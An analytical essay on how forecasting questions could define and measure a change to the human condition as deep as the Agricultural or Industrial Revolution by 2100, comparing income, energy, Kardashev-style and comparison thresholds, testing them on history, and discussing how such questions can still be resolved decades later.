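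The largest political unit may have less room to grow than the largest city. India and China each hold more than a sixth of humanity, so a world state would have only about six times the population of either. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance that one government would rule 80 per cent of the world's population and economy by 2100.

### Output and income per head

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything produced in the world in a year, adjusted for prices. The trends in GWP and income per head before 1800 differ so much that a question writer has to choose between the two measures deliberately.

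In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark (2006) argues that income per head had no upward trend before 1800. He counts food, clothing, heat, light, housing and furnishings as income, and thinks the average person of 1800 was no better off in these than the average person of 100,000 BC. He estimates life expectancy at 30 to 35 years in both periods, and says people were taller in the Neolithic. If he is right, the Agricultural Revolution either doesn't appear in income per head or appears as a decline.

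Technological progress before 1800 does appear in total output, because better techniques supported more people instead of raising incomes. Clark therefore infers the rate of progress from population growth, and estimates it at well under 0.1 per cent a year. With income per person flat, the fortyfold rise in population between the start of farming and the year 1 implies a fortyfold rise in gross world product (GWP).

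Morris disputes the claim of stagnation. He says that social scientists who find little change between the start of farming and industrialization have looked only at food. A body can use only so much food, but Morris thinks the use of other energy, which has no such limit, grew from about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day among hunter-gatherers to perhaps 25,000 in Roman Italy. His criticism is a little unfair to Clark, whose definition of income includes heating and housing. The remaining disagreement is about evidence. A Roman's tiled roof and iron tools took a lot of energy to make, but it is hard to say how much better off they made their owner.

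Estimates of early GWP can't resolve the disagreement because of how economists construct them. The best-known figures come from the Maddison Project, whose researchers continue the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. For recent centuries they can use national accounts, wages, prices and tax records, but no such records exist for most of the ancient world. Maddison took $400 per person a year, in 1990 prices, as bare subsistence and assigned many early societies an income at or near that level. Multiplying that income by estimated population gives GWP. Differences in GWP estimates for the year 1 therefore mostly reflect differences in estimated population, and the flat line of early incomes is largely an assumption.

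The assumption could be badly wrong. Muehlhauser cites research suggesting that average pre-industrial incomes ranged from subsistence to three times subsistence. An error of that size in the estimate for the year 1 would change the average growth rate up to 1800 by about 0.06 percentage points a year, which is large relative to a growth rate below 0.1 per cent. This uncertainty carries over to models that project GWP from its long history.

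### Comparing prices when the goods are new

Measuring growth since 1800 involves a different difficulty. To compare output in two years, a statistician values the goods of both years at the same prices. The result depends on which year's prices they use, and the two answers drift apart when some goods have become much cheaper. Suppose an economy produces only bread and light, in these invented amounts:

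| | 1800 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves of bread | 100 | 200 |
| Units of light | 1 | 1,000 |
| Price of a loaf | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a unit of light | 100 | 0.01 |

At the prices of 1800, output has grown about 500-fold, from 200 to 100,200. At today's prices, it has roughly doubled, from about 100 to 210. Both calculations are correct. Statistical offices usually avoid choosing between the two sets of prices by comparing neighbouring years, in which prices differ little, and multiplying the growth ratios together.

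That procedure works for goods that existed in both years. A new good has no earlier price to compare with, so the index omits the benefit of having it at all. Antibiotics, for example, had no price in 1836, when the banker Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infection that a course of pills might now cure. Such omissions accumulate over two centuries in which most goods were new at some point.

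Light is a good test because people have always wanted it and it can be measured in physical units. The economist William Nordhaus calculated how long someone had to work to buy a thousand lumen-hours, about what a 75-watt incandescent bulb gives in an hour. It took more than five hours with tallow candles in 1800 and less than half a second with a compact fluorescent lamp in 1992. Conventional price indices did not capture most of this fall in the price of light.

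Brad DeLong tried to correct for goods that were unavailable in earlier times by raising his estimate of growth in world income since 1800 about fourfold. In his series, which Muehlhauser uses, income per head stayed between 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times to 1800 and reached 6,539 dollars in 2000. This is a more than thirtyfold rise, compared with about eightfold without the correction. DeLong's early incomes are also well below Maddison's 400 dollars, which is too low if income measures only how much grain people ate, but makes sense if it also reflects everything they had no chance to buy.

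The uncertainty will be larger by 2100 if that year's goods are as unfamiliar to us as antibiotics would have been to people in 1800. GWP also omits what people get without paying, such as clean air and free software. An administrator who relied on GWP might therefore have to declare a world poor because most valuable things in it cost almost nothing.

### Energy and the Kardashev scale

Power in the physical sense avoids the problem of prices, since a joule in 1800 is the same as a joule in 2100. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified possible civilisations by the power they use. His Type I used about 4 × 10¹² watts, close to what humanity used at the time. Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

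K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

where P is power in watts. Sagan set Type I much higher than Kardashev had, at 10¹⁶ watts, with Type II at 10²⁶ and Type III at 10³⁶.

The world uses roughly 600 exajoules of energy a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm of that is 13.3, so K = (13.3 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.73. Reaching Type I would require 500 times as much power. For that to happen in the 73 years left before 2100, energy use would have to grow by 500^(1/73) − 1, or about 9 per cent a year. It grew by about 2 per cent a year over the past half-century, and at that rate K would be only 0.79 in 2100.

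Shared among ten billion people, Type I power would give each person a million watts, about 90 times what the average American used in 2000. If people generated all this power on Earth by nuclear fusion, the waste heat would equal about 8 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, enough to warm the surface by several degrees.

The scale can also be applied to the past. Five million foragers who each captured 5,000 kilocalories a day would have had a K of about 0.3. The roughly one billion people of 1800, at 20,000 kilocalories each, would have had about 0.6, so the industrial era has added only 0.13. Because K is logarithmic, it can be estimated from poor data. An error of a factor of two in the world's energy use shifts it by only 0.03. For the same reason, very large changes in ordinary life can correspond to small changes in K.

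K also combines population with energy use per person. Most of its rise from 0.3 to 0.6 came from population, which grew two-hundredfold, while energy use per person rose only fourfold. Energy use per person is more informative about the human condition. The world now uses about 50,000 kilocalories per person per day, not counting food. In Morris's table, that puts the average person between the Western core of 1800 and that of 1900, a century or more behind the Americans in the last row.

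Even per person, energy use measures inputs rather than the results people care about. A civilisation that learned to cure every disease with very little electricity would barely move on either scale. Energy use per American has fallen by about a fifth since 2000, as cars, lamps and factories became more efficient and some heavy industry moved abroad. On Morris's energy trait the United States would have lost about 50 points, though few people would say that Americans have lost control over nature. Morris noticed this problem himself, and it is his main reason for keeping the other three traits.

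### Barrow's scale of smallness

The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by how small an object they can manipulate. He marked the levels with a minus sign to distinguish them from Kardashev's.

| Level | What people can manipulate |
|---|---|
| I-minus | Objects of their own size, as in building and mining |
| II-minus | Genes, and the organs of living things |
| III-minus | Molecules, to make new materials |
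| IV-minus | Single atoms |
| V-minus | Atomic nuclei |
| VI-minus | Elementary particles such as quarks |
| Omega-minus | The structure of space and time |

This scale comes closer to what most people mean by control over nature, and it would count an advance in medicine or materials that used hardly any power. But it has no values between its levels, and it is often unclear when someone has reached one. Researchers at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name in 1989, but that is far from manufacturing things atom by atom. Reactors have been splitting nuclei for even longer, though engineers can't assemble nuclei to order as chemists assemble molecules. Humanity is at III-minus, IV-minus or partly at V-minus, depending on whether a demonstration is enough to reach a level.

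The scale also fits the two past revolutions badly. Early farmers changed the genes of wheat and cattle by choosing which to breed, without knowing that genes existed. If that counts, they had reached II-minus thousands of years before anyone made a synthetic molecule. If it doesn't, all of the Agricultural Revolution and most of the Industrial Revolution happened within I-minus. Barrow's levels could help a question writer describe a particular technological route, but they can't show whether a change is as fundamental as the earlier two.

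### Six series on one chart

Muehlhauser charted six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE to see whether their curves bend at the same time. The measures are life expectancy, GDP per head, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. The energy and war-making figures come from Morris. Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

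All six measures stay almost flat for 2,800 years, then shortly after 1800 poverty turns sharply downwards and the other five turn sharply upwards. World life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before industrialisation and then rose by about 36. The bend also appears on a logarithmic chart, which would show growth at a constant rate as a straight line. Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history comes close to this one. By his estimates, the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed almost 10 per cent of the world's population, but neither had a lasting effect on the six measures.

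The comparison also helps put future inventions in perspective. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less in most other countries. Such a cure would be among the greatest achievements in the history of medicine, but the added years would equal only about a twelfth of the gain in life expectancy since 1800.

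The flat parts of the chart are less reliable than the bend. For life expectancy and poverty, Muehlhauser drew a gently sloping line to represent what historians generally believe, because there are no continuous data. The democracy line is zero before 1800 because the dataset starts in that year. The early GDP figures have the weaknesses already described. He expects true figures would show dips for the great plagues. They might also show good centuries that nobody has found, but an earlier rise as large as the one after 1800 would be hard to miss, because so many people were still poor and died young when reliable records began.

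The six lines are also not six independent pieces of evidence. Richer people eat better and live longer, and a society needs energy to make both goods and weapons, so a single cause could bend most of the lines at once. The Industrial Revolution is the usual candidate, though Clark's reading of the English evidence makes even its date uncertain. He finds that productivity growth rose and fell irregularly from 1200 onwards, so one could argue for 1600, 1800 or 1860 as the real break.

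Muehlhauser's chart omits the Agricultural Revolution. He considers it the best candidate for a change comparable in size to the Industrial Revolution, but it came before written records and he found too little data on how people lived during it. Question writers therefore can't use the chart to compare the two revolutions, which is the comparison they most need if their question uses both as its standard.

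He also tried to add slavery to the chart, which he thought might be the best measure of political freedom, but he changed his mind more than once about how its line should look. Serfdom had largely replaced slavery in northern Europe by the late Middle Ages, which suggested an early turning point. But slavery flourished in the Islamic world during the same centuries, and most countries abolished it only after Britain began to press them in the nineteenth century. He collected estimates for each region but ran out of time and left slavery out.

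## Setting thresholds and testing them on history

Question writers have set thresholds in four main ways. They ask whether a measure reaches a certain level, grows at a certain pace, or breaks from its earlier trend, or whether the change is as big as a famous one in the past. The choice affects the answer a great deal, as the twentieth century passes only one of the four rules tested below.

### A level: ten times today's income

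Suppose the question resolves yes if income per head in 2100 is ten times today's level. Income would then have to grow by 10^(1/73) − 1, or about 3.2 per cent a year, over the remaining 73 years. In the series that Muehlhauser uses, average world income rose from 679 dollars in 1900 to 6,539 in 2000, or 2.3 per cent a year, which is less than one percentage point below the required rate. At that pace, income would be about 5.2 times today's level by 2100 and would reach ten times in the late 2120s.

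A level is easy to look up and leaves an administrator little to argue about, but any steady growth eventually crosses it. At 2 per cent a year, income grows tenfold in 116 years without anything unusual happening, so whether it reaches a level by a distant deadline depends partly on how much time the writer allowed.

Levels can also mark a collapse. Muehlhauser would start to worry seriously about an industrial revolution in reverse if a catastrophe killed 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.1 billion people when he wrote) within three decades. He reached this figure by roughly quadrupling the combined death toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza, and he calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. No catastrophe on his list was that deadly, so there is no past case to test the threshold against.

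### A pace: doubling in four years

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) asks whether this will happen before the first one-year interval in which output doubles. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wanted a precise meaning for "slow takeoff", the view that AI's influence on the world will build up gradually. Output that doubles in T years grows by an average of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which is 19 per cent for a four-year doubling and 100 per cent for a one-year doubling. A yes would mean that the world economy had gone through four years of very fast growth before it first doubled in a single year.

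In April 2025 the community prediction, from 221 forecasters, was a 57 per cent chance that world output would double over four years before it first doubled over one year. A simpler question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020), asks only whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050. In October 2025 it stood at 43 per cent, with 92 forecasters, while the older question was still at 57. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because both questions are scheduled to resolve in 2050 and a yes on the older one implies a yes on the simpler one. The older question therefore can't be more likely to resolve yes, provided it resolves no when neither doubling occurs. Many forecasters were probably answering whether a four-year doubling would come first if output ever doubled in a year. A question that uses a pace threshold needs to specify how it resolves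 if that pace is never reached.

It also has to account for rebounds. If a war halved world output and reconstruction restored it within four years, output would have doubled in four years but only returned to its pre-war level. A question listed beside Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) avoids this problem by asking when output will first exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any previous year.

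Some writers want to include sudden declines as well as booms. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of extreme effects on society if AI progress sped up more than threefold. One effect was world energy use halving or doubling in a single year. Either change would be far outside normal experience.

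### A break from trend: progress that arrives early

Economic growth of 3 per cent a year was ordinary in 1960 but would have been extraordinary in 1500. One way to allow for this is to compare a change with the trend before it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked for inventions that had put a technology far ahead of its earlier trend. The group hoped to learn how likely AI is to advance abruptly, but its method can be applied to any measure with a historical record.

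They expressed each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years elapsed

In their example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the jump is 95 years. If the earlier growth was exponential, the same calculation works with logarithms. They recorded jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. Because they subtract the elapsed years, a century without progress followed by a sudden gain of a century's worth doesn't count as a jump.

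The calculation is simple, but it requires a judgement about what the earlier trend was. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. After two jumps in a row, it accepted that a faster trend had begun. It marked a jump as "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new value was a real departure from it.

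AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Large robust jumps supplied on average 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. The researchers had gathered about ninety suggestions to choose from, partly by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs.

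The ten events include the first Egyptian pyramid, the *Great Eastern* (a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it), the transatlantic telegraph, a German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, and nuclear weapons, which put the energy of explosives about 7,000 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons changed international politics and the telegraph changed business, but the *Great Eastern* lost money for years and was eventually used to lay cable. Penicillin, by contrast, did not produce even a ten-year jump in American deaths from syphilis. The printing press cut the doubling time of book production in Western Europe from 104 years to 43, but the data were too sparse to establish a robust jump. A jump in one technical measure is therefore poor evidence that human life has changed. The method suits a forecasting question better when the measure is something like energy or income per person.

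The shape of the assumed trend can also decide the result. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if earlier ships had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years early if they had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The same difficulty arises with world output, which fits a hyperbola over the past 10,000 years, according to the LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. Anyone who takes the hyperbola as the trend could regard the Industrial Revolution as roughly on schedule.

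### A comparison: as big as the Industrial Revolution

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition can be applied without statistics and covers changes nobody has thought of yet. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that it leaves unclear what would make a change comparable. Other definitions they collected are no clearer. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", with no threshold for "radical".

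They propose three levels instead of one:

| Level | What changes | Past examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of life, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As above, and so extremely that measures of progress and well-being change radically, or that seemingly permanent trends reverse | The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions |

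All three levels require a change that is irreversible in practice, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. This condition excludes fads but is far too weak on its own. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, has outlasted the typewriters it was designed for without fundamentally changing human life.

Changes at the middle level have been much more frequent than changes at the top level, which have happened twice. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list of five technological transformations since 1770, from coal and steam to computers and telecommunications, or about one every fifty years. Each involved at least one technology comparable to electricity, so a question set at the middle level would probably resolve yes by 2100 even if change only continued at that rate.

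A question about the human condition can't use their levels unchanged, because the levels classify AI systems by their *potential* impact. A system could qualify as radically transformative even if governments kept it switched off. The definitions also don't require life to improve, and Karnofsky guesses on his blog, Cold Takes, that quality of life fell noticeably with the rise of agriculture.

The statistician and forecaster Nate Silver offers a longer ladder, the Technological Richter Scale, in his book *On the Edge*. The passage quoted by thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, runs from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10, a technology that defines a new epoch for humanity and the planet. The upper levels are the ones that matter here:

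- Level 7: one of the leading inventions of its decade, such as credit cards.
- Level 8: a candidate for technology of the century, such as cars, electricity or the internet.
- Level 9: among the most important inventions ever, such as fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press and (Silver thinks) nuclear weapons.
- Level 10: a new epoch, such as AI taking humanity's place as the dominant species.

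Silver borrows two properties from the earthquake scale: each level is ten times as powerful as the one below and about a tenth as common. He says the inventions at level 9 can be counted on one or two hands. If the ratio held exactly, there would have been roughly 50 to 100 inventions at level 8. But an invention's power can't be measured the way an earthquake's energy can, so the levels rest on examples, which people dispute. Silver puts the blockchain at level 7. thezvi thought this absurd and polled readers on whether the blockchain mattered more than several level-6 inventions. After it lost heavily, thezvi moved it down to a low 6 at best.

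The Industrial Revolution isn't a single technology and isn't among Silver's examples. A report on a 2025 expert survey, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), groups it with the printing press as a "technology of the millennium". Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the same phrase for level 9, with agriculture as the example, and gives the rise of humans as the example for level 10. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* treats the emergence of *Homo sapiens* as the only previous 10. A writer who picked level 10 because it sounds like "fundamental" would therefore set a threshold that neither the agricultural nor the Industrial Revolution reached.

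### Four rules applied to four periods

A rule for this question should count the Neolithic, when farming began, and the nineteenth century, when industry spread, as periods of fundamental change. If Bostrom's list is the standard, the rule should exclude the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. The table shows the results for one rule of each kind.

| Rule | Neolithic | 16th century | 19th century | 20th century |
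|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level:** income per head grows tenfold within a century | No: little or no rise | No: at most 2.2-fold | No: about 3.4-fold | No, but close: 9.6-fold |
| **Pace:** world output doubles in n years, with no earlier doubling in 4n years or less | Yes: doubled in 6,000 years, probably with no earlier doubling in 24,000 | No: doubled in the 300 years to 1600, but had doubled before in under 1,200 | No: doubled about every 40 years | No: doubled about every 19 years |
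| **Break:** energy per person gets at least 100 years ahead of its trend | Yes: about 3,600 years | No: still below its level in the year 1 | Yes: about 550 years | No: about 4 years |
| **Comparison:** level 9 or above on Silver's scale | Yes: agriculture | Yes: the printing press | Yes: the Industrial Revolution | Yes: nuclear weapons |

The incomes are from Muehlhauser's series, with 200 dollars assumed for 1800, and the energy figures are Morris's for the Western core. The comparison row counts the printing press in the century when it spread, not when Gutenberg built it. For the pace rule, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Impacts searched estimates of gross world product for any doubling much faster than all earlier ones. He found two, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC and one between 4000 and 3000 BC. The doubling times for the last two centuries are averages calculated from total growth.

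Whatever the threshold, a level rule for income that includes the nineteenth century also includes the twentieth, because income grew by a larger factor in the twentieth. A threshold of a threefold rise, for example, includes both. Energy per person has the same problem, though only just, since it rose 2.4-fold in the nineteenth century and 2.5-fold in the twentieth. Level rules therefore tend to count the twentieth century, which Bostrom leaves out.

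One could reply that Bostrom's list is at fault. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "Industrial Revolution" for the whole shift to self-sustaining growth, including later growth, so on their definition most of its effects arrived in the twentieth century. This reading is reasonable, but it makes level rules look worse for a question with a deadline. World income was only about 300 dollars in 1850, 50 percent more than in 1800, so an administrator applying a threefold rule that year would have declared that nothing fundamental had happened. If a comparable change began in 2060, income figures might not show it by 2100 for the same reason.

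The pace rule misses the Industrial Revolution because growth sped up in stages. On a hyperbola, output is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date at which the curve would become infinite. Output doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, falling from 80 years to 40 to 20. Kokotajlo's rule requires a doubling time less than a quarter of every earlier one, which never happens on such a curve, however steep it gets. A rule that required a four-year doubling would do even worse, since no period in the table comes near that pace.

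Rules that require the change to happen within a century fail on the Agricultural Revolution for a more basic reason, which is that it was too slow. Output that doubles in 6,000 years grows by about 1.2 per cent per *century*, which is below any sensible threshold for a hundred years of growth. Kokotajlo's rule succeeds only because n can be any length, and the energy rule succeeds only because the Neolithic step in the table lasts 4,000 years. A question that ends in 2100 can't allow such long periods. In that question, "as deep as the Agricultural Revolution" has to mean a change that goes as far in the end but happens perhaps fifty times faster, and the question's writer should say so. It is then fair to drop the time limit when back-testing the rule on the Agricultural Revolution, and test only whether the change was deep enough to satisfy it.

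The energy rule is the only one that classifies all four cases as expected, but two of those results could easily change. The Neolithic result depends on a guess that people captured 6,000 kilocalories a day in 8000 BCE. If they captured 7,000, the jump disappears. Whether the twentieth century counts as a large jump depends on where the earlier trend starts. It was 4 years ahead of the trend since 1800, but about 140 years ahead of the trend since 1600, which would count. Anyone who tries enough measures and starting dates will eventually find a rule that fits four cases, so the fit is weak evidence that the rule will classify a fifth correctly.

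The comparison rule is too loose, since all four periods pass. Replacing "level 9" with "as big as the Agricultural or the Industrial Revolution" would fix the table, but only because the rule would then be defined by the cases it is supposed to find. A back-test can't test such a rule, though it can catch errors in one that uses measurements.

### Joining criteria with "and" or "or"

Since every rule has faults, a writer may want to combine several, such as the energy rule and a threefold rise in income within a century. If a period must meet both, only the nineteenth century qualifies, which leaves out the Neolithic adoption of farming. If either is enough, the Neolithic and the nineteenth century qualify, but so does the twentieth.

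The choice can change a forecast even more. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives each of three criteria a 20 per cent chance of being met by 2100: tenfold income, a life expectancy above 100, and machines doing most of what is now paid work.

| How the criteria are related | All three met | At least two met | At least one met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 10.4% | 48.8% |
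| Partly driven by a shared cause | 10.3% | 18.5% | 31.3% |
| Always occur together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With independent criteria, changing "and" to "or" multiplies the forecast by 61. The middle row assumes a technological breakthrough with a 20 per cent chance of happening. Each criterion has an 80 per cent chance of being met if the breakthrough happens and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't, which still comes to 20 per cent overall. In this case, "or" gives only about three times the probability of "and". Because the criteria tend to be met or missed together, correlation lowers the chance of meeting at least one, as it did for Bostrom's posthuman conditions, but raises the chance of meeting all three.

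The real criteria are probably closer to the middle row than to the top one, since a technology that replaced most labour would also raise output. Forecasters still have to estimate how strongly the criteria are correlated, and they may disagree about that even when they agree on the probability of each one. Requiring at least two of the three criteria is a good compromise. In the example, the probability of meeting that requirement stays between 10 and 20 per cent whatever the correlation, and a single freak result can't trigger or block a yes on its own.

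### What each kind of error costs

If the threshold is too low, changes that are not fundamental will count as fundamental. Most of the forecast probability may then come from changes no deeper than the internet, but readers who see only the headline number will take it as a prediction of upheaval.

If the threshold is too high, some fundamental changes will be counted as no change. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of a change as deep as the Industrial Revolution, but a strict rule would recognise only a third of such changes. The forecast would be 5 per cent, and readers might conclude that the century will be calm. Strict rules also make poor tests of forecasters, because everyone who forecasts 1 per cent gets an excellent score, whether or not they understand the subject.

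Which error is worse depends on what the forecast is for. A government deciding whether to prepare for a transformed economy loses more from a missed revolution than from an unnecessary plan, while a historian asking whether this century is exceptional is misled more by a false positive than by a false negative. The question writer usually can't know who will read the forecast, which is the best reason to publish several thresholds and let readers choose. The Forecasting Research Institute does this by asking its panel how likely AI is to reach each level of Silver's scale, so a reader who thinks only agriculture-sized changes count can ignore the answers about level 8.

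For income per head, a ladder of thresholds could look like this:

| Income in 2100 compared with today | Growth needed per year | Past equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times | 1.2% | The average pace of the nineteenth century |
| 5.2 times | 2.3% | The average pace of the twentieth century |
| 10 times | 3.2% | None: faster than in any past century |
| 33 times | 4.9% | The whole rise from 1800 to 2000, in 73 years |

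All the thresholds on a ladder should share one measure, one deadline and one set of conditions, so that readers can subtract one probability from another. Several Metaculus questions about fast growth nearly form a ladder but don't meet this requirement. Forecasters gave a 43 per cent chance to a four-year doubling before 2050, and a 58 per cent chance to growth of 30 per cent in some year within 15 years of human-level AI, if anyone develops it. Their median date for output to stand 30 per cent above its previous peak was January 2055. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), which stood at 61 per cent with 45 forecasters, is about the order of events rather than their speed.

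When passing a higher threshold means also passing every lower one, subtracting one threshold's probability from another's shows how likely a forecaster thinks an outcome between them is. Someone who gives 30 per cent to income growing at least tenfold and 10 per cent to it growing at least 33-fold is giving 20 per cent to the range between. Someone who gives both the same probability is claiming that if growth averages more than 3.2 per cent a year, it is certain to average at least 4.9 per cent, which few people would defend once they saw it written down.

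## Writing a rule that can be applied in 2100

Whoever applies the rule in January 2100 will probably have been born after it was written, and won't be able to ask the writer what a threshold meant. The year 2100 is as far away as 1953. A careful writer in 1953 might have tied a question to British incomes in pounds, shillings and pence, or to the gross national product of the United States. Britain gave up shillings in 1971, and American statisticians made gross domestic product their headline measure in 1991. The question could have survived either change, as long as the rule allowed someone to convert the figures.

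### What can break in seventy years

Statisticians revise old figures as well as adding new ones, so a rule has to specify which edition to use. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, a question about when world population will peak uses the United Nations' population figures as its main source, in the most recent edition available when the question resolves. A rule that compares two dates also has to take both figures from the same edition. Suppose median income rises eightfold between 2025 and 2099, but statisticians meanwhile adopt a broader definition of income that makes every figure 30 per cent higher. Dividing the new figure for 2099 by the old one for 2025 would show a 10.4-fold rise, which would wrongly pass a tenfold threshold.

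Statistics also come out some time after the period they cover. RyanBeck's (2022) Metaculus question on the growth of world output per head closes on 1 January 2123 but is scheduled to resolve on 2 August, which leaves seven months for the figures to be published.

A deep enough change could also remove the institutions that were supposed to report it. Manifold's *Will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere before 2100?* requires a structure that captures at least 1 per cent of the Sun's output, a threshold that will mean the same in 2100 as it does now. But it also requires at least three independent space agencies to confirm the measurement. A civilisation with about 200 billion times today's power supply might have one space agency or none, and an administrator would then have no valid way to declare a yes.

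A rule for 2100 needs a custodian, copies in more than one place, and instructions for replacing everyone it names, because people forget, lose interest and die. Ted Sanders, commenting on Econlib (2017) about a bet on whether the world would end by 2030, pointed out that it was also a bet that both parties or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. That bet had only thirteen years to run. Websites may not last either. Intrade, once the best-known prediction market, closed in 2013.

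### Fixed numerical criteria

With fixed criteria, the writer lists measurable events in advance, and the administrator only has to check whether they happened. Metaculus' *Will the world remain "normal" through 2030, according to specified criteria?* (2024) takes this approach to a word about as vague as "fundamental". The community prediction was 50 per cent, from 117 forecasters, in one copy of the question and 70 per cent, from 126, in a later one. Readers can't tell from the title alone what these forecasts are about, because the criteria define "normal".

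A question writer should give the deadline as a date and time, although a year's difference matters less for a question about 2100. The Metaculus question has "through 2030" in its title, but it closes on 31 December 2029 and is scheduled to resolve the next day. If the criteria follow that schedule, all of 2030 is left out. Metaculus's guide to writing questions warns against titles that give a mistaken impression of when and how a question might resolve.

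Such criteria can be very precise. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur by 1 January 2030. One milestone concerned MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge for language models. It required a public document showing an average accuracy of more than 80.0 per cent on each task in the test, and almost nobody could dispute whether such a document exists.

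Matthew and Tamay wrote precise criteria for their bet but still chose events that were easier than they had thought. Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* later gave them a 1.9 per cent chance of winning. The criteria weren't written to measure whether passing those milestones has changed the world as much as they expected. The wording also depends on somebody still publishing results for every task. Researchers tend to stop reporting a test once it has become too easy, so a model could be good enough to pass without any document to prove it.

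Lists of events also reflect what people expected when they wrote them. Manifold's *What significant changes in modern life will occur by the year 2030?* collected users' suggestions for deciding whether the world of 2030 would look "shockingly similar" to the present. The suggestions included meeting a humanoid robot in public without surprise, Americans spending 100 million hours a week in virtual-reality headsets, and driverless cars covering 1 per cent of miles driven in the United States. These are sensible tests for a few years ahead, but a similar list from 1953 would probably have included household robots and atomic cars and left out the internet.

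A rule that uses numbers can also be unclear. One answer to a Manifold question about the next worldwide crisis is "350+ million climate-displaced persons annually", but the question's criteria mention 30 million people in one half of a sentence and a 500 million threshold in the other. Even with perfect data, an administrator would have to guess which number the writer meant.

When researchers at the University of Waterloo chose indicators of human welfare and social change, they required each one to be specific and to have good data that was accessible worldwide and updated often enough to be useful. Someone writing a rule for 2100 should also ask whether the quantity would still make sense if money, jobs or bodies became unusual.

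### A panel of experts in 2100

Experts alive in 2100 can take account of things nobody foresaw. Isaac King relies on them in his Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe ...*. He plans to ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, "superintelligences" and anyone else who could reasonably be called an expert what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing human extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The market stood at 38 per cent, which is best read as the answer traders expected the experts to give.

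If King has died, whoever is in charge of resolving the market should run the poll as closely as possible to how he would have run it. The question can then still be resolved, but his successor has a lot of freedom, because the rule doesn't specify how many experts to ask or whether to use the mean or the median of their answers. If 60 experts say 5 per cent and 40 say 90 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 39. The Waterloo team found its experts in a more orderly way. It asked professional organisations to nominate people with optimistic, pessimistic and realistic outlooks, received 68 names from 28 scholars, and chose 34 people from a range of disciplines.

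One user objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, since the experts can only answer if humanity has survived. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without being overwhelmed by knowing that it ended peacefully. It seems right that survival would lead the experts to underestimate the risk, though nobody knows by how much.

Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* tries to correct for survival mathematically. Its experts will describe humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 to 2100 with a Beta distribution, a curve for an uncertain probability that has two parameters, α and β. The average of the curve is

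average = α ÷ (α + β)

and each observed success adds 1 to α. The experts will have seen one success, humanity's survival, so the market's creator subtracts 1 from their α. If they answered α = 3 and β = 2, an average of 60 per cent, the correction would give α = 2 and an average of 50 per cent.

Subtracting 1 from the parameter removes the fact that humanity survived, but not what the experts have learned about why. If they know that AI turned out to be easy to control, that knowledge will still influence their judgment.

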